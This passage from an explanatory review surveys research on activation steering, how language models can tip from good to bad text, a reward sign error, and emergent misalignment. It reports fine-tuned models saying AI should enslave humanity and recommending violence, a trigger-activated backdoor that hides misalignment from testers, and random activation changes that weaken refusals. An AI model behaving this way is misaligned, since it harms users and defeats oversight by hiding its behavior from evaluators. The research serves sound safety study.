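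*What Can We Actually Steer?* found that adding more of the vector first strengthened most traits and then weakened them, while coherence fell steadily toward zero. A low trait score at high steering strength can therefore mean that the model is no longer writing sensible text.

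## How large a change to activations must be

Weak steering may change nothing, and strong steering can garble a model's text. How large a change must be to affect the output depends on its direction and on how close the model already was to a different output. Small changes in most directions barely affect later layers, but models are more sensitive along directions that represent concepts.

### Activation plateaus

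An activation plateau is a region around a normal activation within which small changes barely alter the later computation. To find its edge, researchers rotate an activation *a* toward some direction while keeping its length constant, so that any effect comes from the new direction and not from a longer or shorter vector. If *u* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *a*, rotating by an angle α gives

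*a*(α) = cos(α) *a* + sin(α) |*a*| *u*.

They put the rotated activation back into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with the original run. The plateau ends at the angle where the difference rises sharply. Rotating an activation by α moves it by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, so a 10° rotation moves it by 17% of its length and a 40° rotation by 68%.

Stefan Heimersheim, in *Interim research report* (2024), rotated activations near the start of GPT-2's smallest version. When the starting activation came from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Starting activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features. Even when they imitated the strengths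 of the features in real activations and the angles between them, the plateaus were less pronounced than around real activations. The model is therefore most robust to changes around the activations it normally computes.

Later layers shrink a change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after researchers added a vector, the cosine between the altered and original activations returned toward 1 over the following layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateau a little more and sharpened its edge. The plateau vanished when they held constant the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. Holding the output of the attention blocks constant made little difference.

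Even on a plateau, small changes to activations have some effect. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small changes through a model's layers and found an almost exactly linear response, so halving the original change halved what remained of it in later layers. These small effects can matter when the model is almost undecided between two words.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word. They replaced one prompt's activation after the first layer with the other's, in 50 steps along the straight line between them, and measured how far the final activation shifted.

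Janiak and colleagues moved along the line between two prompts' activations in a small Qwen2 model and tracked the final activation. It stayed almost constant, jumped partway along the line, and then stayed almost constant again when the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". It changed steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". They conclude that the activation space contains stable regions that follow differences in meaning. The examples don't fully separate meaning from grammar, since "very" and "in" mainly differ in which words can come next. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

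The evidence about training is clearer. In untrained models, the final activation changed steadily between the two prompts. The jump became sharper as training progressed, and it was also sharper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. These results come from 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts. Janiak and colleagues saw similar patterns in several other model families but not in Gemma. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that the Pythia models became robust to small changes in their input vectors during training, around when some of their activations grew enormous.

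Sharper boundaries make a small change less effective in the middle of a region and more effective near its edge. The effect also depends on what lies across the boundary. In these experiments, the line ended at an activation that real text produces, so the model continued as if it had read the other prompt. A large change can therefore produce different but still competent output.

However, the researchers chose the destination and had a prompt that produced it. A value flip would require a region from which the model competently gave, for example, careless medical advice, and these experiments didn't look for one. They also tested the model's prediction at only one position in the text, whereas a disposition has to persist through whole answers and across many questions.

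### Early evidence about sensitive directions

Heimersheim's report also claimed that the output changes sooner when an activation moves toward another real activation than when it moves toward a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues found the same with straight-line changes. The change in output rose most sharply after a distance of about 21 toward real activations and 26 toward random ones with the same mean and covariance. A typical activation had a length of 56.

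*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from one activation toward another adds the new one but also subtracts the original, and the subtraction itself has a strong effect. The paper instead used the difference between two other activations. Differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random ones with matching covariance, though both had more effect than directions spread evenly over the whole space. Much of the apparent sensitivity to meaning had come from the subtraction, and some of the rest from the uneven variance of activations. Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result.

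### The 2026 test of concept directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) designed a stricter test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They asked whether a model is more sensitive to a concept direction than to a mixture of two such directions.

They computed 33 contrastive directions, each the difference between the mean activations for two matched sets of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Fourteen directions represented concepts like gender, wealth, honesty and refusal, ten represented natural languages, and nine represented programming languages. They rotated activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B toward one direction, another, and mixtures of the two. They measured the response at the second-to-last layer and recorded the angle at which the median over 30 short texts passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was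 half the largest response to the less responsive direction.

If the two directions cross the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂, the fitted formula for a mixture is

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^*p* + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^*p* = 1,

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture and α is the angle at which it crosses. The exponent *p* measures how much the model favors the pure directions. Suppose that each crosses at 30°. If *p* is 2, an even mixture also crosses at 30°, so neither direction is special. If *p* is 2.3, the mixture has to reach about 31.5°. If *p* were infinite, the model would respond only to the larger of the two components, and the mixture would have to reach 45°.

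The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made the random differences by averaging differences between randomly paired texts. These directions therefore share the uneven variance of real activations but represent no particular concept.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
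| Found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held at other layers, with other measures of the response, and when the researchers added a vector instead of rotating. Mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

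An exponent above 2 matters because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than its space has dimensions. Such a model needs to respond to each feature without responding to the interference from many small overlaps. With an exponent of exactly 2, it can't single out more directions than there are dimensions, and any mixture of two equally sensitive directions is as sensitive as either. An exponent above 2 makes this possible because spreading a change over several features weakens its effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

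The true exponent may be higher than 2.3, because contrastive directions only approximate the features that a model uses. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. But a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for the highest exponents found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

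Plateaus may also arise because the model pushes unusual activations back toward the ones that text normally produces. A commenter on Heimersheim's report argued that plateaus don't require superposition, since a model that answers correctly must ignore many small variations in its input. The measured difference between concept directions and the controls stands under either explanation.

The test also can't distinguish a reversal from a reinforcement, because the underlying model of the response uses the absolute size of the change along each direction. A push toward honesty and an equal push away from it have the same effect in the model.

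### What an average over random directions hides

These results show that models tolerate small changes to their activations, but the average effect of random changes understates the risk from changes along learned features.

The exponent accounts for only a modest part of this. If the formula held for an even mixture of 4,096 equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 would make the sine of the required angle about 1.7 times as large as for a pure direction. A random step in that many dimensions falls short of an aimed one by a much larger factor, about 64.

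Directions also differ greatly in sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in next-word probabilities and found that the most sensitive directions they tested were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. The concept directions for gender and wealth had more effect than random ones on most texts, but on as few as 63% at some angles.

Rotating Gemma-2-9B's activations moderately toward a concept was enough to change what it wrote. Given the opening "The other day I met someone who", the unmodified model wrote about a man moving to Austin, Texas. It wrote about a woman's earrings after a 20° rotation toward the feminine end of the gender direction, and about someone with no money for food after a 30° rotation toward poverty. These rotations move the activation by about 35% and 52% of its length, respectively.

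Reversing a concept that holds 0.1% of the variance, as in the earlier example, takes a rotation of less than 4°. A model might not respond to such a small change, but we can't conclude this from a plateau measured with random directions. Even along the right direction, the angle at which the response reaches half its maximum may not be the angle at which the answer changes.

The size of the change needed also depends on how close the model is to choosing a different word. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had five copies of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model discuss how to finance health care. The model always chose the most likely next token. When the top two candidates were nearly tied, changing one activation in a late layer altered the text within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. When one candidate was far ahead, this happened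 in none of 2,560 trials, even though some of the changes were as large as the activation.

The direction of the change also mattered. A change meant to narrow the top candidate's lead altered the text in 43% of trials, while an equally large change in the opposite direction altered it in 2.5%. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end, and three reached a different final decision. They selected these 15, so we can't use the share to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. The committee was also choosing among three plausible policies, and switching from one to another is not a value flip.

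Some learned features are also hard to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to add each of 100 refusal-related features in Gemma-2-2B to raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The required strength ranged from 2 to 10 for 88 features, and the other 12 had not reached the target at the maximum strength of 20. Features with many close neighbors among the autoencoder's directions tended to need less strength, perhaps because adding one also partly activates the others. About a quarter of the test outputs at the layer where they added the features were too degenerate to score.

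*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a similar dependence on strength for sycophancy. In a Gemma model, vectors for critical roles became distinguishable from random ones only as the researchers increased the strength. Stronger steering doesn't necessarily produce the opposite behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), more steering on two traits, persistence and risk calibration, made a model less likely to ask the user for input but didn't lead it to do anything else instead. For a third trait, eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made the model worse, and stronger steering produced a stable new behavior. The text also broke down at different strengths for different vectors, so no single length separates a safe change from a destructive one.

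In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), only one of 313 answers from a 27-billion-parameter model met the criterion for misalignment at the weakest steering strength, and all 313 were coherent. The misalignment rate was also low at high strengths, but only because much of the output was nonsense.

### Random changes and lost safeguards

Large random changes to activations sometimes weaken safety behavior. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that these changes raised a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The revised 2026 version lowers that range to between 1% and 13%.

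As with the fine-tuned models that stopped refusing, this is the loss of a safeguard, not a value flip. A random change can disrupt a refusal without pointing at the opposite of the model's values. If refusal depends on several parts of the computation working together, changes in many unrelated directions could interrupt it. That random directions rarely point at the opposite is good evidence against an accidental value flip, but it gives little reason to expect safeguards to survive.

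### Tipping from good text to bad

In all these experiments, researchers altered the activations from outside. A model's own text also changes its later activations, because the model reads what it has written before choosing each new word. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) propose that this feedback can tip a model from good text into bad. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) traces the mechanism to a single effective attention head.

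Let *A* be the vector for the prompt, *B* the average vector for good answers and *D* the average for bad ones. Attention combines the text so far into a context vector, and the model produces whichever kind of answer has the larger dot product with it. At first the context vector is just *A*, so the model starts with a bad answer if *A*·*D* is greater than *A*·*B*. Otherwise it starts with a good one, and each good statement moves the context vector toward *B*. If *B*·*D* is greater than *B*·*B*, each good statement favors a bad answer over another good one.

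Leaving out a scaling constant, the number of good statements before the first bad one is

*n* = (*A*·*B* − *A*·*D*) exp(*A*·*B*) / [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*)],

rounded up. Suppose that *A* = (0.5, −1), *B* = (1, 0) and *D* = (1.1, 0.5). Then *A*·*B* is 0.5 and *A*·*D* is 0.05, so the model starts well. But *B*·*D* is 1.1 and *B*·*B* is only 1. The formula gives 2.7, so the model makes three good statements and then a bad one.

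For this delayed tipping to occur, the bad vector *D* must extend further in the direction of *B* than *B* itself does, as in the example, where the two have a cosine of 0.91. A bad vector of the same length as *B* can't meet this condition. Neither can an exact opposite, because if *D* = −*B*, then *B*·*D* is negative and each good statement makes the next one more secure. Delayed tipping therefore leads to bad text whose vector resembles that of the good text. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round" are plausible candidates, since they share most of their words.

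Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million weights, including GPT-2. They averaged six phrases each for *B* and *D* and used activations from the second-to-last layer. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, the geometry agreed with a separate reading of whole sentences about whether bad text appeared. Both failures involved negation, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the vector for the false claim. After they excluded two cases near the boundary, the formula also correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the remaining 16.

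The formula's 16 correct predictions out of 18 are weaker evidence than they look, because always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 cases. If the cases were independent, a method that was right 72% of the time would score at least 16 about 9% of the time by chance. The cases aren't fully independent, since some of the models share training data. The raw dot products also include the large component that most activations share, so a difference in length between *B* and *D* could shift the prediction in the same direction for every prompt.

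*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. When the model processed a question about whether the Earth is flat, the dot product of the context with *D* − *B* was slightly negative in the earliest layers, which favors the good answer. It then turned positive and grew to about 400 times its early size. For a question about the capital of France, the corresponding quantity grew only 25-fold. The starting vectors therefore wouldn't have predicted the outcome. Johnson and Huo also ran Llama-3.1-70B, but only to see how its answers to one kind of prompt varied as they made its word choice more random. That experiment doesn't test the formula's predictions about timing.

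GPT-2 has had no training in honesty or safety, so a switch from true to false statements doesn't reverse a trained disposition. In a model with such training, tipping would be closer to the keyword cases described earlier, where the text triggers a behavior that the weights already support. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that safety training can move *B* and *D* far enough apart to prevent tipping, but they expect some new topics or hostile prompts to bring it back.

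For the most capable chatbots, the evidence is indirect because Johnson and Huo couldn't measure the activations. They cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT answers to risky prompts were harmful. They also analyze 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who had come to harm. The share of earlier text that was harmful strongly predicted whether the next message would be harmful, but the length of the conversation did not. This fits the tipping model, but any chatbot that tends to continue in the tone of the conversation would produce the same pattern, whatever its internal dot products.

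## Reversals produced by training

A steered model goes back to normal when researchers stop steering it. Training changes the model's weights, so a reversal caused by training will last. In a few experiments, training has made models fluently do the opposite of what their developers wanted. In others, models trained on one bad habit developed many more, and researchers disagree about whether the models' values have flipped.

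### A reward with the wrong sign

OpenAI's accidental sign error of 2019, described earlier, happened to a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the quantity that training was supposed to maximize:

*R* = *r* − β log(π / ρ).

Here *r* is a reward model's estimate of how highly people would rate a continuation of a story. The original model gives this continuation a probability of ρ, and the model in training gives it a probability of π. The second term penalizes drifting from natural text, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

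Reversing the sign of the whole formula would give −*r* + β log(π / ρ). This would favor text that people dislike and that the original model would almost never write, so the result would be gibberish. The bug also reversed the penalty's own sign. The paper doesn't show the code, but its account makes sense if the two reversals of the penalty canceled out and left −*r* − β log(π / ρ).

With the penalty in place, the best possible model π is proportional to ρ exp(*r*/β) for the intended reward and to ρ exp(−*r*/β) for the flipped one. Apart from a constant, log π is therefore log ρ + *r*/β in the first case and log ρ − *r*/β in the second. The two models depart from the original in exactly opposite directions, just as "good" and "bad" lay on either side of their shared part, *c*. Both keep log ρ, which includes all of the original model's ability to write English.

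Suppose the original model writes a cheerful continuation 50% of the time, a neutral one 49%, a sexually explicit one 1%, and gibberish once in a trillion attempts. Let the rewards be 2, 0, −8 and −8, and β be 1.

| Continuation | Original model | Intended reward | Flipped reward, penalty intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 49% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Explicit | 1% | less than 0.0001% | 98% |
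| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | almost never | 1 in 10 billion |

In this example, people dislike gibberish as much as explicit text, but the penalty keeps gibberish rare. A model flipped this way can only exaggerate what the original could already write.

Training then amplified the effect of the small bug. The standard setup used 2 million sampled continuations in batches of 1,024, with four updates per batch, or almost 8,000 updates that could each change every weight. The bug reversed the goal of training rather than a value the model already had, because GPT-2 had not previously been trained to prefer cheerful stories. The same error in a later round of training could have reversed an existing value. The human raters did their job correctly throughout, but the bug caused the model to learn to write more of what they rated low. OpenAI's researchers suggest giving raters something like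 Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tried a more literal reversal in 2022. They subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector, τ. Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ moves the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction.

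Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. This mostly removed the toxic behavior and left the model fluent, but it did not give the model an opposite vice or virtue.

The result probably differs from the sign error because the two kinds of training specify different things. A reward ranks every continuation from best to worst, so its negative also has a highest-ranked continuation. A set of toxic comments shows only one behavior. The ordinary model rarely produces that behavior, so there is little to remove, and the comments don't specify what lies beyond an absence of toxicity. Weights also affect behavior far less directly than the reward affects log-probabilities, so reversing a set of weights needn't reverse the behavior.

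### From insecure code to enslaving humanity

Most research on reversals now concerns emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study (2026). Some of these answers claimed AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended violence.

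*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the work, describes two controls. In the first, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause it, and the model must be learning something from the fact that nobody asked for the security holes. In the second, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it was then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

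Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes three small Qwen models, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice. On prompts about other subjects, the model trained on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, the one trained on risky financial advice 35%, and the one trained on reckless sports advice 27%. Only coherent answers counted.

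### Evidence for a shared direction

If one direction controlled every kind of misalignment, a small change along it could reverse many behaviors together, like the shared sign errors discussed earlier. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for such a direction by computing the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers for models fine-tuned on different datasets. Most of these directions had cosines above 0.8 with one another, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another.

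A finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggests a possible reason. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as showing that harmful fine-tuning moves a model toward general misalignment more easily than toward misbehavior confined to one subject. Training a model only to predict bad medical advice may therefore make it generally misaligned, because that change is easier to find.

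Daniel Arturi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changed a model's weights within a shared subspace, meaning a limited set of directions. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found the ten autoencoder features mentioned earlier, several of which represent characters with bad morals. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. That few examples could hardly teach a model good conduct from scratch, so its earlier training must have remained largely intact.

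Haseeb and Tahir traced the convergence to particular attention heads. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned a later activation toward the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads in each model and kept the top five. Three heads were in the top five for all three kinds of bad advice. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance that all three would share even one head would be below one in a thousand. However, heads just before the layer where they measured the effect may have had an advantage because of their position.

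They then restored the original output of the five selected heads while the fine-tuned models wrote.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After restoring the five heads | After restoring random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not decline in the test, which used only nine prompts. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other parts of the network must contribute to it. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another reproduced 59% to 119% of their usual effect on the model's preference between two fixed answers.

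All three datasets consist of advice, but *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers insecure code, in four families of models with 1 to 3 billion weights. A single difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of activations with 99.6% accuracy, and steering along it suppressed much of the misbehavior. When the researchers translated a direction from one model into another's activation space, it often changed behavior there too, but the effect was no longer specific to that direction. A control fine-tune on secure code showed that the direction came from the content of the training data, not from fine-tuning itself.

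The features that cause misalignment are also not always the best ones for undoing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the features that most strongly made Qwen and Gemma 2 misaligned failed to realign them across subjects. Strengthening a different feature that fine-tuning had weakened worked well, cutting misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67% in a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. If a single axis ran from good to bad, movement in both directions should involve the same features.

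### Spillover between neighboring features

Why would training on insecure code strengthen anything harmful? Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive an answer from superposition. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code changes an activation *h* by

Δ*h* = α*d*,

where *d* is the direction for insecure code, with length 1, and α is the size of the change. The reading for another feature *j*, with direction *d*ⱼ, therefore changes by

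Δ*f*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ · Δ*h* = α (*d*ⱼ · *d*) = α cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If a toxic feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the insecure-code feature, strengthening insecure code by 10 also strengthens toxicity by 2, although no training example was toxic. A feature more than 90° away would get weaker. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code and toxic language ended up close together because people often discuss bad coding practices in angry or abusive posts.

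To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most strongly associated with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and for toxic text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code.

This model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the highest of 100 such cosines is typically about 0.05. The second figure is the fairer baseline for 0.209, which is an average of maximums. Insecure-code features have about four times that baseline similarity to toxic features, while secure-code features are no closer to them than chance would predict.

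Two aspects of the method could have inflated this figure. First, a feature that appears on both the insecure and the toxic list has a cosine of 1 with itself. If a sixth of the insecure features were also on the toxic list, that overlap alone would raise the average from 0.05 to about 0.21. Second, the researchers found the code features by asking the model to classify each sample as insecure or secure and recording the activation just before it answered. Some of the "insecure" features may therefore represent a negative verdict more than anything about code.

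| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Similarity of secure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

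Within the Gemma family, models with closer features became more misaligned. The other two models did not follow this pattern, and the rank correlation across all five is only 0.3. Gemma-2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after fine-tuning on secure code, while the original model gave none. Secure code was no closer to toxic features than random directions would be, so closeness can't explain those answers.

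The classroom control is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Training a model to write insecure code for a security class should also strengthen its insecure-code features, and the neighboring toxic features with them, yet the broad misalignment did not appear. The theory would have to add that the user's request changes which features training strengthens. That is plausible, but then the cosine alone would not predict the outcome.

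A data-filtering experiment gives the theory better support. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the samples closest to toxic features. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. The model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code about as well as the one trained on a random half, which suggests that the filter did not simply remove the insecure code. Filtering by a language model's judgment of how dangerous each sample was worked almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. Showing that closeness causes misalignment would require moving the features apart and checking whether the misalignment goes away.

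Even if the theory is right, spillover would strengthen harmful features rather than reverse good ones. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78°, far from the 180° between a direction and its opposite.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations for 822 prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, and measured each prompt's cosine distance from the average activation for the training data. After the fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful fine-tuning.

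The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, in the layer where the correlation was strongest. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.2 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. So distance is a good predictor of which regions of the activation space fine-tuning affects, but probably a poor predictor of its effect on any one answer.

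The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises with the same content, and insecure code as advice. The misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average in the code format. Most test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming exercises, which may be why advice datasets produce so much misalignment.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to give harmful medical tutoring was likely to give harmful finance tutoring too, but less likely to write harmful summaries. Some prompts left more room for a harmful answer than others, so part of this pattern comes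 from the prompts rather than the models.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) provides some causal evidence for this view. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for test prompts much as it did for training prompts. When the researchers added the shift from the training prompts to the test prompts' activations, misalignment rose, and at higher strengths the text became less coherent.

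Li and colleagues also compared misalignment directions between datasets in different formats. Two of their datasets are unrelated to security or safety. In one, the model expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the other has the same content rewritten as code.

| Model | Datasets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
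| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The high cosines that Soligo and colleagues found hold among datasets written as advice or chat, but not between those datasets and code. The directions for medical advice and insecure code are unrelated rather than opposed.

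Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the misalignment direction found in Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

The angle doesn't support the conclusion that the insecure-code direction was protecting the medical model. Removing a direction *u* from an activation *h* changes the component of *h* along another direction *v* by −(*h*·*u*)(*u*·*v*). With a cosine of −0.04, the change along *v* is only 4% of the amount removed. Either the activations had a huge component along *u*, which is possible given the large mean that most activations share, or removing *u* damaged something else, such as features that help the model refuse. Removing other large components unrelated to misalignment would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result is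 strong evidence against a universal misalignment direction that developers could safely delete from any model.

### Appended tokens

Small changes to a prompt had large effects on the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues took the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, in 200 different ways. The meaning of the questions hardly changed, but the average evil score for a question varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model.

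Part of this variation is probably sampling noise, because each score is an average over only 30 answers. If 30% of the answers scored 90 and the rest scored 0, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 averages would differ by about 40 points even if the added tokens had no effect. The measured spreads are larger than that, so the tokens most likely had an effect, but a smaller one than the full spreads would imply.

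Distance from the training data did not predict which tokens would make the answers worse (correlations between −0.06 and −0.12). The usual misalignment direction worked for one model but not another. Li and colleagues then subtracted the average training activation from each prompt's activation and used regression to find the direction along which the difference best predicted evil scores on ordinary prompts. Without further fitting, this direction predicted the effects of added tokens (correlations of 0.53 to 0.75) and of paraphrases (0.33 to 0.42).

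So a random change to the prompt can have a predictable effect on behavior. The model turned the random tokens into activations that varied along directions it had learned, rather than evenly over all directions. Fine-tuning had also already given these models both good and bad behavior. A random token can switch such a model from one to the other, as a keyword can, but this isn't evidence that it could do the same to a model without the harmful fine-tuning.

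### Is it easier to reverse a model than to restore it?

Askin and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences of steps, where they could control everything. Each task had two valid answers. In one task, they were the last step in the sequence and the first. The model learned both kinds of answer during its initial training, and further training taught it to always give the "aligned" kind. Neither kind is harmful, so the experiment tests how reversals spread, not what a malicious model would do.

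The reversal took ten updates of 16 examples each, all from one task and one domain. Afterwards, the model gave the other answer 84% to 93% of the time on that task in all five domains, with almost no invalid answers. These 160 examples reversed a behavior that about 16,000 examples of that task had taught. So few were enough because the initial training had already taught the model both answers. Other tasks changed by between almost nothing and 78 percentage points, and tasks that selected steps in a similar way changed the most.

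Steering this model toward misalignment was easier than steering it back. The researchers found the main direction along which the activations of the aligned and flipped models differed. Adding five times the typical difference to the aligned model cut its share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting three times the typical difference from the flipped model raised its share only from 55% to 64%, averaged over all tasks. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a second artificial world. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the steering strengths differ and the flipped model had less room to change. But if fine-tuning had added the same vector to every activation, subtracting that vector once should have undone the whole change.

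Further training easily reversed misalignment in real language models. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, even when the harmful data had covered a different one, so good behavior generalized more widely than bad behavior had. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this, which would also explain why Wang and colleagues needed so few examples.

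Bad behavior can also return even after visibly harmful examples are filtered out of the training data. Askin and colleagues used a misaligned Llama model as the teacher for a copy of the original, well-behaved model. The copy, or student, trained on the teacher's answers to everyday questions, with anything harmful removed. On average, the teacher gave misaligned answers 83% of the time and the original model 7%. The student reached 58% when trained on the filtered answers alone, and about 70% when training also used the probabilities that the teacher assigned to words. When math problems replaced the everyday questions, the students reached 25% to 32%.

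### Reversal, persona or local generalization

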